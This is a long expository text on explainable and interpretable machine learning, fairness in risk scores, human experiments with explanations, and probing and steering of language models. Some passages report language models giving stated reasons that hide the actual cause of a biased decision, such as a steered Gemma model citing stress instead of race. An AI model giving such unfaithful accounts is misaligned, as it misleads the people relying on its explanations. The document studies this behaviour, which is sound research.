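Some critics think post hoc explanations are worthless for important decisions. Hatherley and colleagues quote Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. They also report a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks.

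Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing an AI system's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Doctors often explain a diagnosis in a way that doesn't match how they reached it, yet colleagues still rely on what they say. An approximate explanation might help a doctor predict how a system's output would change for a different patient, or decide when to overrule it. In one study they cite, radiologists who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the system's output.

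They also recommend combining these explanations with information about who designed the system, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail. They reject the idea that the black box problem has a single solution, and want hospitals to keep monitoring a system's performance after they start using it.

This is a good defence of using explanations to improve diagnosis. Rudin's argument proves only that a simple explanation must leave something out, which may not matter to the doctor but often matters when the concern is discrimination. A heatmap that is accurate for most patients could mislead for a minority. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be biased themselves, though they think better training methods can reduce this bias, and that explanations may fail to reveal when a system relies on a spurious correlation.

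Their comparison with human experts is less reassuring here too, since the reasons people give can also hide discrimination.

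## Models built to be readable

Rudin (2018) objects to post hoc explanations and proposes building models that don't need them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that decisions about matters such as bail, medical treatment and credit should rely on models that people can read in full.

Rudin argues that complex models don't predict better than readable ones when the inputs have clear meanings, as in criminal records and credit histories, although many people assume they do. If a readable model predicts equally well, there is little reason to accept the risks of an opaque one. One risk is that an explanation cites inputs the model doesn't use, as Jain and colleagues' imitation of COMPAS may have done with race. Another is that users don't know what the model leaves out. Rudin reports that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge,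 and suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. Companies have little incentive to offer readable models or report their accuracy voluntarily, because they can't easily charge for each use of a formula that fits on a card.

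### Rule lists, points scores and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The first one that applies to a person gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS, which produced this list from ProPublica's Broward County data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
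2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of (error rate) + λ × (number of rules). If λ is 0.005, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least half a percentage point. To avoid checking every list, the program calculates the best result that any list with a given beginning could achieve, and discards all lists with that beginning if this result is worse than that of the best list so far. On the Broward data, it found the best list within a second and took about a minute to prove that no better one existed among its candidates.

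A points score adds up small whole numbers. In an example Rudin gives, a program chose the inputs and the points to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. The score gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of S points means a risk of 1 / (1 + e^(1 − S)). A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, a risk of 73%, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 27%.

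An additive model has a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the prediction:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that can have almost any shape. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, and people can view these terms as coloured grids.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model on 14,199 patients' records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model's age curve is about −0.25 up to age 50 and rises to about +0.35 at 85. For a patient whose other details imply a 10% risk, being under 50 lowers the risk to about 8%, and being 85 raises it to about 14%.

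### The asthma pattern

According to the same model, asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so a hospital that relied on it might have sent these patients home.

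Researchers had found the same pattern in the 1990s in a set of readable rules trained on pneumonia data. They had also trained more accurate neural networks but decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. The additive model later revealed two likely examples, since chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues point out that doctors can delete or redraw a misleading curve.

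Doctors could recognise the mistake because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other features of the curves are harder to interpret. Risk jumps slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' activity, health insurance or willingness to seek care early. The curve cannot show which explanation is right. A curve's direction can also depend on which other inputs the model has. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), if the model were retrained with an added input that is highly correlated with asthma, asthma itself would probably raise the predicted risk.

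### Spotting a proxy in a rule list

Anyone who reads the Broward rule list can see that it flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 19-year-old woman with no record. With an opaque model, an auditor would need paired tests to discover this difference.

The list doesn't use race. Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use it in one set of tests, and none of the best lists did. But the third rule depends on prior offences, and Black defendants in the data had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A reader who knows these averages can predict that the rule will flag Black defendants more often. The CORELS lists wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, as COMPAS did.

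Reading the list narrows the search for the proxy to age, sex and criminal record, but identifying it requires the averages, which come from the data. The list also doesn't show why the averages differ. Black defendants may have longer records because of differences in offending, in where police patrol or in which cases prosecutors pursue, and the rules would look the same whichever explanation was true. Angelino and colleagues claim only that a transparent model makes fairness much easier to debate, not that their lists are fair.

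### How accurate readable models are

On the Broward data, the rule lists were right about 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula using only age and the number of past convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the accuracies as 67% for the formula and 65% for COMPAS. Online volunteers who read short descriptions of the defendants averaged 62%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

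COMPAS is itself a fairly simple formula, though a secret one, so these comparisons reveal little about the value of complexity. equivant also objected that Dressel and Farid had no independent validation sample. Training and testing a formula on defendants from the same county may give it an advantage over a score designed for wider use.

Angelino and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested several complex methods on the same data, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. But predicting "no new charge" for every defendant would have been right 54% of the time. All the methods were poor predictors, perhaps because the records contain little else that would help.

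Caruana and colleagues' medical data allow better predictions. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues mention that one from the 1990s beat logistic regression on the pneumonia data by about 0.02. That would make it at least as good as the best additive model.

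The readmission model is only partly readable. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,400 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Unlike a post hoc explanation, those terms are an exact part of the calculation. But a proxy spread over hundreds of terms with small effects, like the one spread over the lender's 101 questions, would be easy to miss.

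Recent comparisons on tabular data (rows and columns of named inputs) mostly support Rudin on additive models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a modern additive model, beat XGBoost, a popular method based on boosted trees, on a collection of regression datasets. Some other opaque models did better than the EBM.

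*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested IAIML, an interpretable model, on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. Its average AUC was within 0.014 of that of boosted trees, with 14 to 28 times fewer components to inspect. EBM was slightly more accurate than IAIML but had a much larger table of values to read. IAIML searches for pairs of inputs that matter only in combination, so it might identify a proxy like the lender's combination of phone contract and hour of application. It performs worse when three or more inputs interact.

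The simplest models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Across seven datasets, logistic regression scored 0.015 to 0.62 lower than XGBoost, and single decision trees scored 0.015 to 0.19 lower.

It is also hard to know in advance which readable model to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and a method that searches for equations did best at predicting quantities. The ranking was not stable for yes-or-no predictions, which include most lending and hiring decisions. For these, the characteristics of a dataset also did not reliably indicate which method would do best, so a lender would have to try several.

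### Images and free text

People can't make sense of a rule about one pixel, and they often learn little from a single word in a résumé without its context. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally the best models when data are plentiful, although boosted trees usually beat them on tabular data.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and add up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the model's calculation. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from.

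Networks that match image patches are still much less readable than a rule list. A person can see which two patches the network matched but not what makes them similar, because the network learns its own measure of similarity. A match between two chest X-rays might depend on fine texture that networks, but not radiologists, can use to predict race. Similarly, an employer could score résumés on a few named qualifications, but if a language model extracts those qualifications from the text, that earlier step is still opaque.

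### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Rudin theorizes that accurate readable models are so common because many models can usually predict almost equally well from a limited number of records. Together, these models are called a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model.

By the same reasoning, the set may include models with smaller disparities. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in group A and 50 of every 100 in group B would repay a loan. The lender can approve either people who live in postcode 1 or people who have paid their rent on time for five years.

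| Rule | Correct decisions | Approved from A | Approved from B | Good borrowers rejected in A | Good borrowers rejected in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 70% | 80 | 30 | 5 of 60 | 25 of 50 |
| Rent record | 70% | 60 | 50 | 15 of 60 | 15 of 50 |

Each rule approves 110 of the 200 applicants and makes 60 mistakes. A program that selects rules by accuracy alone could therefore choose the one with a 50-point gap over the one with a 10-point gap.

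Under American law, an employer that has justified a rule that affects groups unequally can still lose if the plaintiff identifies an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer that trains only one model has not shown that the model's disparity was necessary. Searching for an alternative requires records of each applicant's group, but not readable models.

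A less discriminatory alternative may not exist. The Broward rule lists and COMPAS are about equally accurate, and their errors differ by race in much the same way. If lenders search hundreds of models and choose the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be small partly by chance, so they need to check the model on new applicants. This is especially important because chest X-ray models that were fairest at one hospital were often not the fairest elsewhere.

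An input's importance can also vary between models in a Rashomon set. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* examines the importance of race in 350 nearly optimal models trained on the COMPAS data.

### The theorem that simplicity creates inequity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplification can itself harm a disadvantaged group. They consider an organisation that ranks applicants and admits the highest-ranked. The theorem has these main assumptions:

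- An applicant's true merit depends on their characteristics and not on their group.
- The greater the merit a set of characteristics implies, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one.
- A simple rule sorts people into bins using only some of their characteristics, and gives everyone in a bin its average merit.
- No two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average merit by coincidence.

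Under these conditions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that admits applicants with at least as much average merit and at least as large a share from the disadvantaged group, however many places there are. For some number of places, the alternative does strictly better on both measures.

Suppose a college has 100 applicants from each group, and almost nobody succeeds there without both strong grades and a strong essay.

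| Applicant's strengths | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and essay | 56 | 6 |
| Grades only | 24 | 14 |
| Essay only | 14 | 24 |
| Neither | 6 | 56 |

To keep its rule simple, the college ignores essays and admits people with strong grades in random order. About 62% of them will succeed, and 20% come from the disadvantaged group. A better rule would first admit the six disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and strong essays, then the others with strong grades. If the college has only six places, all six students admitted under this rule will succeed, and all come from the disadvantaged group. The advantage shrinks with more places, and at 100 places both rules admit the same people.

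Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result is that ignoring information creates a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with strong grades, 70% of the advantaged group (56 of 80) would succeed, compared with 30% of the disadvantaged group (6 of 20). A college that can't see essays would admit more successful students by favouring the advantaged group. If it could see the essays, knowing an applicant's group wouldn't improve its predictions. They cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after some places barred employers from asking about criminal records.

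The theorem does not show that complex models are generally fairer. The better rule in the example uses group membership, which the law may forbid, and puts disadvantaged applicants ahead of others with the same strengths. If the college had 62 places and instead ranked everyone on both grades and essays, all its students would succeed, but only 10% would come from the disadvantaged group, half the share under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example.

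The assumptions also leave out common problems. If a lender's records reflect past prejudice, a more complex model may only reproduce the prejudice more precisely. The proof also doesn't directly apply to an additive model that gives every combination of inputs its own score, because such a model doesn't put people in bins. But the theorem identifies a harm that reading a model can't reveal. The college's rule looks harmless, and nothing in it shows that some rejected applicants wrote excellent essays.

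### Accuracy and interpretability in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that a blanket preference for simpler medical models is a "lethal prejudice", because patients could die from the less accurate diagnoses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than why.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. Some pathologists in a study they cite wanted software mainly for pointing out suspicious areas, and did not need it to be very accurate. Doctors may also ignore or misapply advice they can't understand, so a less accurate system that they do understand could lead to better treatment. Whether people catch more errors with such a system has to be tested in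 experiments.

London is right that readability would be a poor reason to accept many more missed cancers. But he assumes that accuracy on past records measures how well a system will work in use, and the pneumonia data are a counterexample. A network that had learned the asthma pattern would have scored well for predicting that patients with asthma would survive, because those in the test data had also received intensive care. The test would not have shown the danger of using the network's predictions to send such patients home.

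## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice discrimination

An explanation or a readable model can prevent discrimination only if the person who sees it notices the problem and decides differently. Experiments have measured how fair people feel a system is, whether they detect that it is biased, and whether they make fairer decisions with its help.

One outcome can easily occur without the others. A loan officer who doesn't know where each group lives may see that Model 2 marked an applicant down for their postcode and think that fair. A colleague who does know may detect the bias but not know which rejected applicants would repay, and so leave the 20-point gap unchanged.

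Research on explanations often ignores these differences. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles and collected their claims about how explanations make AI fairer. Many of the claims were vague, relied on unstated moral assumptions or credited explanation methods with abilities they lack. One article described explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". Deck and colleagues reply that a fully transparent model can still be unfair. Their survey sorts claims but doesn't estimate the size of any benefit, because that requires experiments.

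### Ratings of fairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers in the United States to rate predictions of reoffending. The predictions came from a simple model trained on the Broward County data. One version of the model used race and counted being African-American against defendants. For the other version, the researchers altered the training data, which reduced the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each worker judged six defendants, including two whose predictions in the first version would have changed if their race had been different. Workers saw one of four types of explanation:

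- the weight of each input, shown as plus or minus signs
- the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age band, whose outcome matched the prediction
- the changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction
- the share of past defendants with identical details whose outcome matched the prediction

Workers rated the altered model as fairer. They also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others, and the last two types of explanation, which concern the individual defendant, widened this gap. The contrast was clearest between explanations that gave the changes that would reverse a prediction and those that used plus and minus signs. The problem is hard to miss when an explanation states that a defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white.

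The ratings also depended on what people already believed. A third of the workers thought using race to predict crime was fair or neutral, and they did not rate the first version as less fair than the altered one. A high rating can therefore come from someone who noticed that the model used race and didn't mind.

This was an easy test of detection, because the explanations named race and the researchers asked about fairness after every case. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a similar result for hiring. People rated decisions as less fair when the AI gave a discriminatory reason than when it cited the applicant's experience or gave no reason. According to the paper, a real employer would not give such a reason, because that would mean admitting to breaking the law.

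### Bias through gender and bias through a college

When a model relies on a proxy, an explanation of its predictions doesn't name the protected attribute. To find out how much this matters, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 online participants to predict whether people would repay small loans on time. The researchers took real records from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower a fictional gender linked to repayment, so a model trained on the data learned to favour men. In one version of the experiment, they gave the model and the participants each applicant's gender. In the other, they gave the applicant's college instead, and attending a women's college counted against the applicant.

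Participants first judged five men and five women using the model's predictions. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, so the women's rate was two-thirds of the men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers did not mention fairness until this round was over. They then told participants that the model was biased, and told some of those in the college version which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

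The table shows the statistically significant changes. For the college version, the rows involving a warning cover participants who also learned about the colleges.

| Comparison | Bias through gender | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| Chart against no chart, before any warning | More people noticed unfairness; decisions became less equal | No change in noticing; decisions became less equal |
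| After the warning against before, no chart | No change | More people noticed; no change in decisions |
| After the warning against before, with chart | No change | More people noticed; decisions became more equal |
| Chart and warning against neither | More people noticed; no change in decisions | More people noticed; no change in decisions |

The result in the first row is the most worrying, because the charts made decisions less equal even when they helped people notice the bias. Participants who saw a chart approved fewer women but about the same number of men. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. In the college version, some participants who saw a chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college. After the warning, one participant still wrote that "if the AI is discriminating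 it probably has a good reason to".

Adding the warning to the charts made decisions in the college version more equal. But people given both did no better than people given neither, so the warning may only have undone the harm from the charts.

Goyal and colleagues report that the charts made participants more accurate, but this is weak evidence of better judgement. The researchers had invented the applicants' genders, so they had to estimate whether each altered applicant would repay, and their estimates included the link they had created between gender and repayment. Participants who followed the model's bias therefore got some credit for accuracy. The results on noticing bias are also limited because every model in the experiment was biased, so a participant who called every AI system unfair would have counted as having noticed.

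### Overriding the right recommendations

People who suspect bias may override an AI system more often without getting better at choosing when to do so. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 online participants, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The AI's recommendation was right for eight biographies. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

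Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group got no explanation. For the other two groups, LIME highlighted the words that had led to each recommendation, with a different model for each group. One model used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used gendered words, including "husband", "wife" and pronouns.

On average, participants rated the model that used job-related words 3.5 out of 5 for fairness, and the model that used gendered words 2.5. The two models made the same recommendations, including the same stereotyped mistakes, so the difference in ratings came only from the highlighted words.

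Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. But among participants who saw gendered highlights, the extra overrides associated with lower ratings affected about as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the experiment, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw job-related ones. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related highlights and 58% with gendered ones, and the differences were not statistically significant.

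The gendered highlights still made the error rates for women and men more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights the gap was 9.7 points, and with job-related highlights it was wider than without explanations.

The choice of biographies helps explain how errors can become more equal without becoming rarer. The AI labelled six women as teachers, and three of them were. A participant who overrode all six recommendations would correct three mistakes and make three new ones. An AI used in practice would presumably be right more often, so overriding it indiscriminately would make decisions less accurate.

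These results seem to conflict with those of Goyal and colleagues, whose participants made less equal decisions after seeing that a model used gender. One possible reason is that anyone can see that a pronoun is not evidence of a person's job. Judging whether a stranger will repay a loan is much harder, so people may rely more on the chart. Another possible reason is that Goyal and colleagues compared approval rates, while Schoeffer and colleagues compared errors. Neither experiment can show which difference explains the apparent conflict.

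Employers will probably see job-related highlights more often than highlights that mention gender. Companies that sell screening software have an incentive to avoid explanations that mention gender, and language models that favoured women in hiring tests did not mention gender in their stated reasons. If recruiters react as these participants did, job-related highlights will make them more willing to accept biased recommendations.

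### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing the whole model helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. The experiments did not involve discrimination, but they test this question well because the formula made the same predictions whether or not participants could see its workings.

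In the first experiment, people used a formula with either two inputs or eight, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. Those who saw the two-input formula's weights were the best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the eight-input formula's predictions, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

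The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with prices typical of the whole country had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's details distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms.

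Lenders could easily copy the third experiment by asking loan officers for their own decision before showing them the model's. The note is harder to copy when the mistake is discrimination. Three bathrooms are obviously too many for one bedroom, but an applicant who has a prepaid phone and applies during the day doesn't look unusual, even if the lender's model treats that combination as a proxy for group B.

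### Charts that show a system's bias

Another approach is to tell people directly how biased a system is each time they use it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles included a photograph. The researchers based the profiles on the COMPAS data but copied each criminal record across race and sex, so the groups had identical records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. No real AI produced the recommendations or the charts; the researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the recommendations across groups.

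Daish and colleagues report that the charts significantly reduced bias compared with decisions made alone. They calculated each participant's racial gap as the absolute difference between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a gap measured this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased. The last column of the table shows what the average gap would have been if participants had tossed a coin for every candidate.

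| Condition | Decisions per person | Average racial gap reported | Average gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The match is so close that the experiment gives almost no evidence that the charts made decisions fairer. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

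Even after watching a video about how to read the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown only 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

### Lay participants and warnings about bias

All the participants in these experiments were members of the public. A recruiter might recognise a women's college that an online worker has never heard of, and a loan officer knows more about who repays. Professionals are also held accountable for their mistakes, whereas Schoeffer and colleagues' participants lost only five pence for a wrong answer. But experience doesn't guarantee that people will correct a biased system. The doctors who reviewed the health-care algorithm's recommendations removed very little of its racial bias.

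The experiments were also short. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study saw the model favour three of five men and two of five women, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. A loan officer who handles hundreds of applications has more opportunity to notice a pattern, but would still find it more easily in a table of approval rates by group than in hundreds of separate explanations.

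What researchers tell or ask participants can also affect the results. Schoeffer and colleagues asked about fairness only after participants had made all their decisions, to avoid prompting them. Dodge and colleagues asked after every case, which probably made people more alert to race than they would be at work. Goyal and colleagues asked every participant about gender fairness between the two rounds and then gave them all a warning, so the improvement in the second round could come partly from the question.

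A warning also requires someone to have found the bias already. Goyal and colleagues accept that fixing a model would be better than warning its users, but point out that a company using another firm's model may be unable to change it. That company could warn its staff about women's colleges only if it had tested how the model treats them or the supplier had told it.

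## Experiments on models' internal workings

Explanations generated by language models often omit race and gender, but researchers who have a model's parameters can examine its activations instead. A probe can show that the activations contain information about race. A sparse autoencoder can isolate a pattern in the activations, which people can then name by looking at the texts that produce it. To find out whether the pattern affects a decision, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the decision changes.

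### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a simple formula trained to predict an attribute from a model's activations. If h is the list of activations for a text, a probe for membership of group A might calculate

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here w is a list of weights, c is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the text being about group A. The experiments on chest X-rays showed that a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the attribute.

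A probe can also pick up peculiarities of the data it learned from. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on the activations of three open language models as they read sentences from clinical notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, and others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. They then calculated which words each probe's direction would make the model more likely to write. For notes that only hinted at race, the direction for White patients made words such as "Russian" and "Moscow" more likely, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data. At another hospital, this probe might mainly detect Russian speakers.

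An auditor has to choose an attribute before training a probe. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Training keeps most z values at zero for any given text. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to a microscope because it can separate concepts that share neurons because of superposition. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

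Feature labels depend on which texts the labeller reads. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) describes a feature that a public database had labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it responded to the replacement of heart valves and tubes. Another feature, labelled as being about highways, responded to blood vessels, apparently because both subjects involve bypasses. The researchers had to relabel the features using medical text before they could look for bias.

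Probes and labels don't show what a feature does. To test that, researchers can steer the model by adding to its activations along a chosen direction, ablate a feature (usually by setting it to zero), or replace some of the activations with those from a different input.

### Causal mediation inside a network

Researchers can apply the causal theory of direct and indirect effects inside a network by replacing activations. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using it to study how GPT-2, an early language model, associates occupations with gender. In one intervention, they replaced a word such as "nurse" with "man" and traced how the change affected the output through particular neurons and other components.

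Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, write the effects as follows:

- Total effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))
- Direct effect = total effect − indirect effect

Y is the model's output. The first number in brackets is 0 for the original text and 1 for the changed text. M(0) and M(1) are the activations of one network component for the original and changed text.

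Suppose a model gives "he" a 20% chance of being the next pronoun after a phrase about a nurse, and an 80% chance when "man" replaces "nurse". The total effect of the swap is 60 percentage points. The researchers then feed in the "man" version but hold one group of neurons at the activations they had for "nurse". If the chance of "he" falls from 80% to 65%, the indirect effect through those neurons is 15 points, and the direct effect is the other 45.

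"Direct" has a narrower meaning here than it did in the lender example. The 45 points pass through other parts of the network, so both effects belong to the internal pathway. These effects are much easier to measure than the effects of group membership on where people live, because researchers can run the network with any combination of text and activations and don't have to assume anything about hidden causes.

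According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), Vig and colleagues found that the gender effects in GPT-2 were concentrated in a small part of the network, that components could strengthen or suppress them, and that they could be divided into direct and indirect effects. Zhao and colleagues put the share of neurons involved at about 4%. These findings showed that researchers could locate a stereotype inside a model, but GPT-2 was completing sentences rather than judging applicants.

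### A feature that linked Black patients with crime

Ahsan and Wallace looked for similar associations in two versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used hospital discharge summaries from adults who had reported their race as Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The researchers passed each summary through the model and a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and recorded each feature's highest activation. They then trained a probe to predict race from these values.

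In both models, the most useful feature responded to mentions of Black identity. By itself it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, which is better than chance but far from reliable. It also responded to preterm labour and high blood pressure during pregnancy, both of which are more common among Black patients. More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. There were similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

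To see whether the feature affected the output, they gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to begin by stating the patient's race, then answer yes or no and explain its answer. The researchers ran the test with and without steering, which increased the feature's activation from z to

z + α × (the highest activation of any feature)

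where α sets the strength. The steered model named the patient as Black in all cases for the smaller model and in 78% for the larger one. The share of patients it considered at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with features for White identity changed it by −1 and +9 points.

None of the models' reasoning mentioned race as a factor. In one example, the unsteered model found no sign of risk in the notes. After steering, it labelled the patient African American, answered that there was a risk, and gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons. This is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning than most paired tests provide, because the researchers knew what had caused the change.

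The experiment is weaker evidence about how the models treat actual Black patients. The feature responds to violence and arrest as well as to race, so increasing it may have added a suggestion of violence to the patient's record. The method for choosing the strength of the increase, α, also favoured large effects. The researchers based the choice on the share of "yes" answers in a separate set of 100 cases, divided by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. The comparison with White identity shows that the association is lopsided, but the figures of 51 and 80 points are not estimates of the disparity that patients would experience. A paired test that wrote each patient's race into the same notes would give a closer estimate.

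### How steering can create effects absent in normal use

Steering can push activations to values that no real input produces. Suppose a lender's network computes an internal number g, which is 1 for applicants from group A and −1 for those from group B. The chance of approval is

50% + 10 points × max(0, g − 3)

Every applicant has a 50% chance, because g never exceeds 3. A researcher who steers g to 5 will see the chance rise to 70% and may conclude that the network favours group A. The connection between g and the chance is real, but it has never affected an applicant. It could do so after further training, or if an unusual application raised g above 3.

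Features that combine several concepts create a different problem, because steering one of these features increases all of its concepts together. Replacing activations with those from a matched input is usually safer, because the model has produced each value on a real input, but the combination may still be new. If researchers run the model on "man" and replace some of its activations with those from "nurse", the rest of the network receives a mixture that no sentence would produce.

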